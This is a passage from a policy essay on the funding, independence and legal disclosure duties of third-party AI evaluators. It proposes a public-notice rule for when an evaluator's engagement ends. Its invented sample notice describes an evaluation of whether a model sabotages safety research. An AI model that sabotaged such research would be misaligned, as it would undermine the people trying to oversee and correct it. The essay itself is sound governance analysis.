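Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is probably the most useful result for anyone judging an AI evaluator, because a good record under one set of terms may not carry over to another.

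The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The way the regulator enforced the limit explains this pattern. It ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The size of the average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme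 readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. No group got only random assignment or only back-checks.

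The timing gives some evidence about the bonus's effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But auditors had also just seen how their first-year readings scored, and more audit firms took part in the second year, either of which could have contributed to the jump. The reform had also raised reported pollution in the first year, before the bonus began, so the bonus can't account for the reform's whole effect.

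Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks mattered by themselves. Auditors that had recently had a surprise back-check at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other such plants. The deterrent grows quickly with the number of falsified reports. An auditor that falsified its reports on ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, would face an 89% chance of at least one.

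Higher pay alone was probably not enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that, without monitoring, auditors would have kept the extra money or passed it back to their clients. They also expected central payment to do little if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. The experiment therefore does not show that a central fund alone would cut false reports by 80%.

### Who funds AI evaluators

METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. According to its *About METR* page, donations fund it, including money from foundations, from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other developers have given it model access and tokens, the units by which they normally charge for use.

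METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes had written that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, provided the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Former employees who still own shares could have a similar interest, so it is worth checking how an evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy treats them.

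Epoch AI, which has also tested models before release, is another nonprofit that relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of at least $70,000. The largest recent one was $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Donor funding protects Epoch from pressure by developers but can leave it dependent on one donor. A reader would want to know whether a donor that large has a financial interest in any of the companies being tested.

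Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes. Checking Accenture's independence requires knowing what other business it does, or hopes to do, with Anthropic. Anthropic's rule that its evaluators should not depend on it financially is reassuring only if outsiders can see enough of the accounts to check whether they do.

An unpaid evaluator needs the developer to give it access to the unreleased model it is testing, but it could buy the tokens it uses for other research or ask a donor to pay for them. For example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026. An evaluator that did this would depend on the developer only for what the test requires, so it would lose less if the developer cut it off.

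### Ways to change who pays

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and want people to wait for a time before moving between the two kinds of employer. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for AI audits. Five possibilities, along with Gujarat's back-checks, affect different parts of DeAngelo's calculation:

| Remedy | How it helps | What it doesn't fix |
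|---|---|---|
| Cap on revenue from one client | No single client is worth protecting at any cost | Dependence on access |
| Ban on consulting for audit clients | Removes the extra profit at stake | Dependence on the audit fee |
| Levy paid into a common pool | The developer can't reward or punish through the fee | The developer may still choose the evaluator |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the evaluator misses a problem | Losses that the policy doesn't cover |
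| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't shop around or dismiss the evaluator | The developer still controls access |
| Random re-checks | Raise the chance of discovery | Judgements that nobody can re-measure |

Revenue caps suit auditing better than AI evaluation. Audit rules often cap the income a firm can earn from one client at 10% to 15% of its total. An evaluator that worked with four developers could earn at most 60% of its income from them under a 15% cap, and at most 40% under a 10% cap. A large consultancy could earn the rest elsewhere, but a specialist would find that hard. METR would meet either cap because it gets no income from developers, but it would still depend on them for access.

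Limits on consulting are already common in auditing. The European Union caps non-audit fees at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years, so a company that pays $2 million a year for its audit can buy at most $1.4 million of other services from the same firm. Gelter also argues for restricting what auditors may sell to their clients. The Australian results suggest that such limits have a drawback, because auditors may learn useful things from the other work. In AI, Goodfire both does evaluation for OpenAI and helps with its training runs. This dual role could teach Goodfire a great deal about the models, but it also gives Goodfire a stake in the success of the work it describes.

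A pooled levy could charge developers according to their revenue or their spending on computing, so the amount each pays wouldn't depend on what evaluators find. The fee has to cover thorough work, or evaluators will cut corners as auditors in Gujarat did. If each developer can pick its evaluator from an approved list, evaluators will still compete to be picked.

Insurers seem like natural customers for honest evaluations, since they pay when something goes wrong. That incentive works best for frequent, moderate losses. If a policy pays out at most $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of it and has little reason to pay for a close look at the worst risks. Insurers competing for a developer's business might also accept a lenient evaluator. They could also use the findings to set prices without sharing them with the public.

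Having a third party assign evaluators does the most to remove the threat of dismissal, but evaluators will then want to please the third party. A regulator that answers for accidents will probably want accurate findings, while a ministry promoting its national AI industry might not. Anthropic has taken a step towards third-party assignment by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over who reviews its risk reports, though the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a frontier model and each must learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

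No matter who assigns the evaluator, a developer keeps much of its leverage if it can delay access or withhold documents. An unpaid evaluator would therefore benefit more from a right of access, set out in law or in a contract that the developer can't easily end, than from any change in fees.

Re-checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to try. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests without any change to who pays, provided the developer kept the same version of the model available for a few weeks. Paying a bonus for accuracy would be much riskier. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large gap usually meant that the auditor was wrong. Two AI evaluators can run identical tests and reasonably disagree about what the results mean for risk. If they were paid a bonus for agreeing, they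 would learn to guess each other's conclusions, and an evaluator that noticed something the other had missed would be penalised.

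## Finding out what laws and standards require

Governments have begun to write rules for external evaluation, but none of the main rules requires anyone to tell the public that an evaluator has withdrawn.

The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and California and New York have laws on frontier models. In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed compulsory audits in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises a voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September. Developers whose shares trade on an American exchange must also follow securities law.

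| | Must there be an external evaluator? | Must the developer name it? | Must anyone disclose limits on its work? | Must anyone disclose that its work has ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Usually, if the developer has signed | To the regulator | Its access and resources, to the regulator | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No, only the extent of outside involvement | No |
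| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No, only the extent of outside involvement | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, for large developers | To the regulator | Yes, to the regulator | No |
| White House accord | Yes, but the accord is voluntary | No | No | No |
| US securities law | No | No | Only if silence would make another statement misleading | Rarely, under general rules |

Disclosure to a regulator helps the regulator, but it leaves other readers where they were.

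### The European code

The European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company that follows it meets the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't follow it have to prove compliance another way.

The safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

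The developer then sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. In it, the developer must explain its choice of evaluator, describe the access and resources the evaluator had, and include any evaluator reports that confidentiality allows. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must justify that. The public gets a summary at most.

The duty to justify the absence of an independent evaluator is the closest the code comes to requiring notice of a withdrawal. It works best when an evaluator turns the job down and nobody replaces it. If an evaluator spends three days on a model and then quits, the developer could argue that an independent evaluator did take part, so there is no absence to justify. The AI Office might work out what happened from the description of the evaluator's access, but it would have to ask.

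### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers how it uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

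A developer could probably satisfy that last requirement with one sentence, such as "an outside organisation tested the model for nine days". The developer wouldn't have to name the organisation or say that it had planned to stay for twenty. For a very capable model that took less computing power to train, the developer wouldn't need to provide the summary at all.

The framework may be more useful to readers than the summary, because the law requires a developer to comply with its published framework. If Arden, the invented developer of Larch 3, promises in its framework to have every new model independently tested and its only evaluator quits, Arden must find another evaluator, change the framework, or break the law. It has 30 days to publish any material change, along with a justification. A reader who saves copies of these frameworks could spot a dropped promise even if nobody announced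 the evaluator's exit. This won't work if the framework promised outside testing only "where appropriate", because Arden wouldn't need to change it.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, was amended in 2026, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's on third parties, so it has the same gaps. Early versions of both bills would have required annual independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

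### The federal draft

The federal draft would bring back compulsory audits. Within a year of the draft becoming law, and every six months after that, each large developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), an evaluator licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The IVO would check whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its safeguards were adequate.

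Obernolte and Trahan also offer a pass mark, which AI evaluation has lacked. Under their test, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. I doubt that IVOs would reach consistent results, because they would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk. Two IVOs could agree that a model's expected harm was $5 billion and still disagree about whether it passed, if one put the benefits at $20 billion and the other at $2 billion.

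The draft is much stronger on access. A developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose security restrictions only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Refusing access could cost it up to $1 million a day. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. These provisions come close to the legal right of access that would most reduce an evaluator's dependence on a developer's goodwill.

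That report would go to the Center, however, and the draft exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. The developer would also have to give the Center the IVO's name within 30 days of the audit. The public would get periodic summaries of IVOs' findings across the industry. For each new model, the developer would also publish a statement, much like the one California requires, of how much a third party helped assess it.

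The draft's sections on transparency and verification don't cover an IVO's resignation, dismissal or replacement. If Arden's IVO left the day after finishing its January audit, the Center might not find out until it saw a different name on the July report. By contrast, a listed company that loses its accountant must announce it within four business days.

Arden would have a reason to replace the IVO quickly, because failing to retain one carries the same daily penalty. A 60-day gap could cost up to $60 million. That is 12% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, but about 0.1% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

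One clause would alert the Center to some of the most alarming withdrawals. An IVO that determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must tell the Center within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and its response must include the IVO's signed opinion on whether the planned fixes are adequate. If an IVO decided on Monday that Arden's safeguards had failed and resigned on Tuesday, it would presumably still have to report to the Center.

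But many withdrawals would involve no such finding. Suppose the IVO resigned because Arden's managers kept postponing interviews. It would have determined nothing about the safeguards, so the seven-day rule wouldn't apply. Normally it would describe the obstruction in its audit report, but an IVO that leaves before the audit ends may never write one.

The draft would also change what outsiders could learn from an exit. Auditors sometimes drop risky clients for fear of lawsuits. An IVO would have little to fear from the courts, because the draft protects it from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. But the Center would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. An IVO might therefore drop a developer to protect its own licence. Outsiders could learn more about the danger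 of the models from such an exit than they learn about the accuracy of a company's accounts when an auditor leaves for fear of a lawsuit.

An IVO's engagements would also end if it lost its licence, which could happen for reasons unrelated to the developer. For example, the Center could revoke the licence because the IVO's methods had become obsolete. If all of an IVO's engagements ended in the same week, that would suggest a problem with the IVO.

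The Center's director could probably require exit notices without a change to the bill. The draft lets the director ask for additional information in the developer's report after each audit and make any other rules reasonably necessary for licensing and oversight.

The audits might not last long, though, because the verification section would expire three years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it. If developers hired their first IVOs at the end of the first year, there would be time for about four rounds of audits. The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not those that regulate deployment. This seems to put California's rules on frameworks at more risk than its rules on what a developer publishes when it releases a model.

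### The White House accord

Under the accord of 29 September, according to Mascellino, companies should set up internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the accord, though accounts differ on whether Musk's company signed as xAI or SpaceX. The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding.

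The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

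Each company can sign a contract with its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the contract may not require the auditor to apply them.

The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord calls for someone to assess whether controls work, while the December statement describes an auditor hired to "monitor model safety". These could be different jobs, since an auditor might confirm that Arden's monitoring software records every action its models take, as designed, without forming any view on whether the models are dangerous.

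Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and a firm could assess controls it had helped design. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who can do them.

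The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to count their existing embedded evaluators. The December statement mentions only an auditor that the company hires, which fits METR poorly because METR takes no payment. When a company announces that it has met the deadline, the first thing to check is whether it has engaged anyone new.

Companies that sign the accord commit to hiring an auditor, but the published deadlines don't require them to keep one. If Arden had signed the accord, hired an auditor on 30 December and lost it on 2 January, it would have met the deadline. Its board committee should learn of the loss, because external auditors are supposed to report to the committee, but neither the committee nor the company would have to tell the public. The government might not find out either.

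### Voluntary standards and assurance levels

Voluntary standards can be more detailed than laws, and evaluators can adopt them without waiting for a legislature. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-1 matches current best practice and is the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

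An audit's level shows how far to trust its findings, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-2 audit might find serious problems while an AAL-1 audit of a worse developer found none. Levels could also reveal a partial withdrawal that nobody announces. If a developer cut back an evaluator's access but the engagement continued, the next report might drop from AAL-2 to AAL-1.

Because the levels depend on access, a developer can keep an audit at a low level by refusing to show the auditor very much. Whether readers should hold this against the developer depends on its reason. In an invented group of 100 developers, 10 have a serious hidden problem, and 24 refuse an evaluator's request for access:

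| | Developers with a problem | Developers without one | Chance of a problem after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, with a good reason that outsiders can check | 2 | 15 | 12% |
| Refused, without one | 4 | 3 | 57% |

A refusal with a good reason barely changes the original 10%, while an unexplained one should worry readers a great deal. A good reason might be that the files would reveal a customer's secrets, particularly if the developer offered to let one member of the evaluator's team read them on site. "Confidentiality" alone is a weak reason, since auditors routinely see confidential files.

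Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically once an important one no longer holds. Suppose an evaluator found Arden's risk to be low provided that Arden kept a certain monitoring system running. Once the evaluator leaves, it can no longer check this, and outsiders have only Arden's word for it. They should therefore gradually put less weight on the old finding, even if the exit was friendly.

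Proposals for AI auditors include an accreditation scheme and standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would supervise the auditors, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body would be well suited to receive notices when auditors withdraw.

AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. OpenAI issued its own guidance on these evaluations in 2026. Neither document has the force of law. An evaluator can turn down work that doesn't meet AEF-1, but the developer can then approach a less strict evaluator. OpenAI's guidance can't bind other developers, and OpenAI is free to revise it. Either document would carry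 more weight if the developer and the evaluator wrote its terms into their contract and told readers that they had.

### What listed developers must tell investors

Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, and Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia were listed before then. All four must announce a change of auditor under Item 4.01, but that rule covers only the accountants who audit a company's financial statements. It would not apply if METR stopped working with Anthropic.

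A separate item on the same form requires a company to announce, again within four business days, that a "material definitive agreement" has ended early, and to describe the circumstances. The agreement must be material to the company and outside the ordinary course of business, so most evaluation contracts are probably too small or too routine to count. The rule also doesn't apply when a contract expires on schedule.

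That leaves the general law on material information. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. American law does not require companies to announce every material fact as soon as they learn of it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements, though a half-truth can.

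A developer's legal risk therefore depends heavily on its earlier statements. If Arden were a listed company and its annual report said that independent experts test every model before release, it would be legally risky to repeat this after the experts had quit. If Arden had never mentioned external testing, it could probably say nothing about their departure. Warnings can mislead too. American courts have sometimes allowed investors to sue a company that described a risk as something that might happen when it already had. Arden should be careful about writing that evaluators "may" stop working with it if one already has.

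To decide whether an uncertain event is material, courts weigh its likelihood against how much it would matter. If Arden is worth $100 billion and its evaluator's exit raises the chance of a disaster that would cost the company $20 billion from 2% to 5%, the expected loss rises by $600 million, or 0.6% of Arden's value. No fixed percentage makes a fact material, and Arden's lawyers could probably make a respectable case either way.

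The test also counts only what matters to investors. If the same disaster would do $20 billion of damage to other people, but Arden expected to pay only $500 million of it, the exit would raise its expected loss by only $15 million. Investors might reasonably not care about that increase, although the danger to the public would be the same. This is the main reason securities law is a poor substitute for an exit notice.

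Securities law also restricts a developer that keeps an evaluator's withdrawal quiet. If the withdrawal is material, executives who know about it can't lawfully trade the company's shares until it is public. The company also can't tell selected analysts or large shareholders without telling everyone. A sudden halt to executives' share sales could therefore be a weak sign of a withdrawal, though companies halt such sales for many ordinary reasons.

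Securities law also bars companies from using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of that law. An evaluator's employee who thought that Arden was misleading its investors about safety testing could report this to the SEC despite having signed such an agreement. The rule would not entitle the employee to tell the public, and it wouldn't help if Arden's models were dangerous but the company had told investors nothing untrue.

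## Drafting a rule for when an engagement ends

No existing rule requires anyone to tell the public when an AI evaluator leaves an engagement. An obvious starting point for drafting one is the notice that listed companies file when an auditor leaves. American law offers two more models for cases where a professional finds something seriously wrong and the client won't fix it. One requires a confidential report to the regulator. The other is a rule for lawyers that the SEC proposed but never adopted.

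### Section 10A

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires an auditor that sees signs of an illegal act to work out whether one probably occurred. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must then tell the company's managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts, and the company's failure to deal with it would justify modifying the audit report or resigning, the auditor must report its conclusions directly to the board.

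The timetable from there is short. Say Northmoor's managers have booked fake sales, and the auditor reports this to the board on a Monday. Northmoor must notify the SEC by Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor has until Wednesday to send the SEC its own report. The auditor may resign, but it must still send the report. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over what it writes in the report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

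The public doesn't see these reports. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission “Rule 10A-1”* explains that the agency treats them like investigation records because they are meant to warn its enforcement staff early. The SEC also thinks the reports improve what companies publish, since a company is unlikely to contradict in public what the agency already has on file. The threat of a report also gives auditors more leverage over managers.

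The SEC has received only about five of these reports a year over 29 years. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, counted 29 reports by May 2003. The SEC had investigated all of them. It had taken action against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other eleven cases without formal action. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter on the Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' website. The accounting profession said there were few reports because companies usually fix the problem once the auditor raises it.

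Five reports a year could mean that auditors' warnings fixed nearly every problem, or that auditors kept quiet about nearly every problem. There is some evidence that auditors kept quiet. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, or about one for every four reports it had received.

### The "noisy withdrawal" proposal

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies before the agency. In January 2003 the SEC approved a rule requiring these lawyers to report evidence of a serious violation up through the company, as far as the board if necessary. It had also proposed a rule for what should happen if the company still did nothing.

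The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) reprints that proposal. It covered a lawyer who reasonably believed that a violation was under way or imminent and likely to do substantial financial harm. An outside lawyer would have had to:

1. stop representing the company, giving "professional considerations" as the reason;
2. tell the SEC within one business day, in the same words;
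3. promptly disown any document they had helped to prepare for the SEC that might be materially false.

An in-house lawyer could have kept the job but would still have had to disown the documents. If the violation had already ended, all of this would have been optional.

The phrase "professional considerations" would have been informative, even though it sounds like boilerplate, because the rule prescribed it for one alarming situation. The disowned document would also have shown investigators where to look.

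More commenters opposed the idea than supported it. Some doubted that the SEC had the authority. Others expected conflicts with state ethics rules and foreign law, or thought lawyers could face lawsuits whether they complied or not. The objection that matters most for AI was that clients would exclude lawyers from any meeting where the lawyers might learn of a violation. Supporters argued that a duty to report internally needs a further measure for cases where the company refuses to act. The SEC cites the law professors Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002) among the supporters.

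The SEC then proposed a milder version. The lawyer would leave and tell only the company, which would have to announce the departure publicly. If the company didn't, the lawyer could tell the SEC but would not have to. This version also covered lawyers who believed the company had fired them for reporting a violation.

| | Trigger | Who files | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-change notice | Any auditor's exit | The company | Four business days | Everyone |
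| Section 10A | An uncorrected illegal act that materially affects the accounts | The company, or the auditor if it doesn't | One business day | The SEC |
| Noisy withdrawal, 2002 | An uncorrected violation likely to do substantial harm | The lawyer | One business day | The SEC |
| Milder version, 2003 | The same, but with substantial evidence | The company | Two business days | Everyone |

The SEC expected about ten disclosures a year from about 18,200 companies under the 2002 version. A rule that applies only when a professional has caught the client doing something seriously wrong will produce very few notices. It wouldn't cover most AI evaluators' exits, including those where the evaluator left because it couldn't find out whether anything was wrong.

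### Which engagements count

The definition shouldn't depend on what the two sides call their work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything, so a rule that covers only "audits" could miss one of the best-known evaluators. A rule that covers only paid work would also miss METR.

The rule would be safer if it covered every engagement in which an outside organisation gets non-public access to a model or company records to assess safety. Exempting work that mainly adds expertise or staff, which Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls supplementation, has some merit, but developers could then describe almost any awkward evaluation that way.

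Developers should have to register these engagements at the start, so that none can end without a record. A register would also show what share of engagements end in withdrawal. Three withdrawals would be alarming out of four engagements but not out of 200.

An entry could reveal an unannounced product, so the developer could register the engagement under seal. The entry could then become public when the model is released or after six months, whichever is sooner. The six-month limit covers models that a developer uses internally and never releases.

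### Which events trigger a notice

The rule has to cover dismissals as well as withdrawals, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to dismiss any evaluator that was about to withdraw.

Non-renewal is harder to cover, because an evaluation of a single model has nothing to renew. The rule could instead require a developer, with each new model, to state whether it had offered work to each organisation that evaluated the previous one. The register would then list an evaluator the developer had quietly dropped as "not invited".

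The register can show a cut in access only if it records what the two sides agreed. If the entry lists 20 working days and the model's full written reasoning, but the evaluator got nine days and summaries, one side should have to file a notice even though the engagement ran to its end.

Engagements that end as planned should also produce a notice. In the earlier example of 1,000 engagements, 925 ended without a withdrawal, so most notices would be routine. Readers would come to expect them and notice when one was missing.

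None of these triggers requires the evaluator to accuse anyone. A separate duty, modelled on Section 10A, could cover an evaluator that has told the developer about a serious danger and seen nothing done. The drafter would have to decide how sure the evaluator must be. The SEC's 2002 proposal discussed the same problem, quoting a legal-ethics expert: "The longer the wait, the more solid the information". But the longer a lawyer waits, the deeper the client may get into the fraud, and an evaluator that waits for proof may still be waiting when the model launches. "Reasonably believes" is probably the right standard for a confidential report, but a public accusation should require more certainty.

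### Who files, and how soon

It makes sense for the developer to file first, because it has more lawyers and stands to lose more money if it breaks the rule. The evaluator should then have to confirm or dispute the entry, and file its own if the developer misses the deadline.

The rule should require the evaluator to speak up. The SEC's milder proposal only permitted the lawyer to do so, which doesn't help much if the lawyer needs the client's goodwill. An evaluator that speaks up when it doesn't have to has chosen to embarrass the developer, but a duty would let it say it had no choice.

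Four business days is a reasonable deadline for auditors, but a developer can launch a model in less time. If the evaluator quits on Monday and the model goes on sale on Wednesday, a notice on Friday comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch. A one-line notice should therefore be due before any release, and a full notice within four business days.

### What the notice says, and to whom

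The drafter can require each side to choose one reason from a fixed list and add up to 100 words of checkable facts. Fixed categories are easier to compare than free text and harder to answer evasively. Free text lets each side explain itself, but companies' explanations of auditor dismissals predicted very little. The list should leave out "mutual agreement", because both sides would default to it.

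Each side should have the right to add a reply of the same length, and no contract should remove that right. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit without unduly influencing its conclusions. Letting the developer see the evaluator's text a day before publication, but not delay publication, would serve both aims here.

They also suggest publishing summarised or redacted audit reports and giving the full versions to boards and, in some cases, regulators. For exits, a public notice could state the dates, the category, the access the developer agreed to and the access it gave, and who ended the engagement. A confidential annex could go to the regulator. Every notice should have an annex, even one that says "nothing to add", because otherwise the public would take an annex as a sign that something was wrong.

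### Successors and protection for the evaluator

Under American audit standards, a new auditor is supposed to question the old one before accepting the job, and to think carefully about accepting if the client forbids this. The lawyers' proposal went further by requiring the company to tell the replacement why the predecessor had left. An AI rule should let the successor ask and the predecessor answer, even if their contracts require confidentiality. Otherwise a new evaluator could take two weeks to learn that the developer doesn't hand over its incident logs.

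Lawsuits are the easier threat to deal with. Section 10A's protection is a good model, but it covers only what the auditor writes in its report to the SEC. An AI rule would have to protect the public notice too. Brundage and colleagues want such protection to depend on the auditor following established good practice, so that a careless evaluator could still be liable.

Protecting an evaluator from losing access is much harder. A law can forbid retaliation, but a developer can always find another reason not to invite an evaluator back. The "not invited" entry would at least make the decision visible. The rule could also presume retaliation if a developer cut off an evaluator within six months of a critical notice, unless the developer proved otherwise.

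### A sample notice

Arden and its Larch models are the invented examples from earlier, and Tarn Evaluation is also invented. The format borrows from Rule 10A-1. According to FindLaw's copy, the rule requires a notice to identify both parties, give the date of the auditor's report and either attach or summarise that report.

| Notice 2027-0142 | Filed 23 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Developer | Arden |
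| Evaluator | Tarn Evaluation (unpaid) |
| Subject | Whether model version 7731 sabotages safety research |
| Planned dates | 1 March to 9 April 2027 |
| Ended | 18 March 2027 |
| Who ended it | Tarn. Arden agrees that this is correct. |
| Reason (choose one) | Developer did not provide agreed access |
| Access agreed | The model without safeguards, its full written reasoning, six staff interviews, the log of internal incidents |
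| Access given | The model without safeguards, its full written reasoning, two staff interviews |
| Evaluator's facts | We asked for the incident log on 3, 9 and 15 March. On 17 March, Arden told us that it would not provide the log before launch. We could not judge the claim without it. |
| Developer's reply | The log contains customer information. We offered Tarn a summary, which it declined. |
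| Findings | None. Nobody should cite this work as evidence for or against Arden's claim. Tarn's 2026 report on Larch 3 still stands. |
| Limits on what Tarn can say | Tarn may not describe the contents of the interviews. |
| Successor | None yet. Tarn may answer a successor's questions. |
| Confidential annex | Filed, as for every notice |

A reader can tell from the notice that Arden withheld something it had promised, but not whether the model is dangerous. The dispute is narrow enough for someone to check whether the log contained customer information and whether Arden could have removed it. The notice would also make it hard for Arden to write in its system card that Tarn had tested the model and found no sabotage.

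The version number comes from a suggestion by Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, to give each version an arbitrary label that identifies it without revealing anything about how it works. The label also helps outsiders check that the version tested was the one the developer released.

### How Arden could get round it

Arden could have kept the dispute off the register by promising less at the start. If the original entry had listed only "access to the model and such documents as Arden considers relevant", withholding the log would not have counted as a cut. The rule could require entries to be specific, but it couldn't easily make Arden agree to broad access.

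Arden could also have given Tarn a series of two-week contracts. When the argument over the log began, the current contract would have run out, and the notice would have read "completed as planned". The register would show that Tarn stopped after the second of several short contracts, and an attentive reader might wonder why it stopped.

The developer could have kept the engagement open and given Tarn nothing to do. If Tarn never resigned, the engagement would not end and no notice would be triggered. The drafter can prevent this by treating ten working days without the agreed access as the end of the engagement.

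The hardest evasion to prevent is a private bargain. Arden tells Tarn that it would love to work together again on Larch 5, as long as the current engagement ends amicably, and Tarn ticks "completed". Penalties for false notices would discourage this, and a disgruntled employee might report it, but the form itself can't reveal a false entry that both sides want.

In its 2003 release, the SEC raised another loophole that would be easy to add by mistake. It asked whether a company should be able to keep a lawyer's exit private if a committee of independent directors judged that the lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since fixed the problem. Super Micro's special committee concluded that the facts it examined did not support EY's reasons for resigning. If a similar exception had applied to auditors, investors might never have heard about the resignation.

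### The case against a rule

**Developers may stop granting access.** Most outside evaluation happens because developers allow it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers bringing in outsiders where appropriate, at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A developer that dislikes having a public record of failed engagements can agree to fewer engagements. It can also exclude evaluators from discussions where they might learn something, as critics of noisy withdrawal predicted clients would do to lawyers.

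The most careless developers would probably pull out first. Suppose evaluators working with ten developers get five serious faults fixed each year, three of them at the two most careless companies. If a rule drives those two away, three fewer faults get fixed each year, and nobody has shown that exit notices would prevent as much harm as those fixes do.

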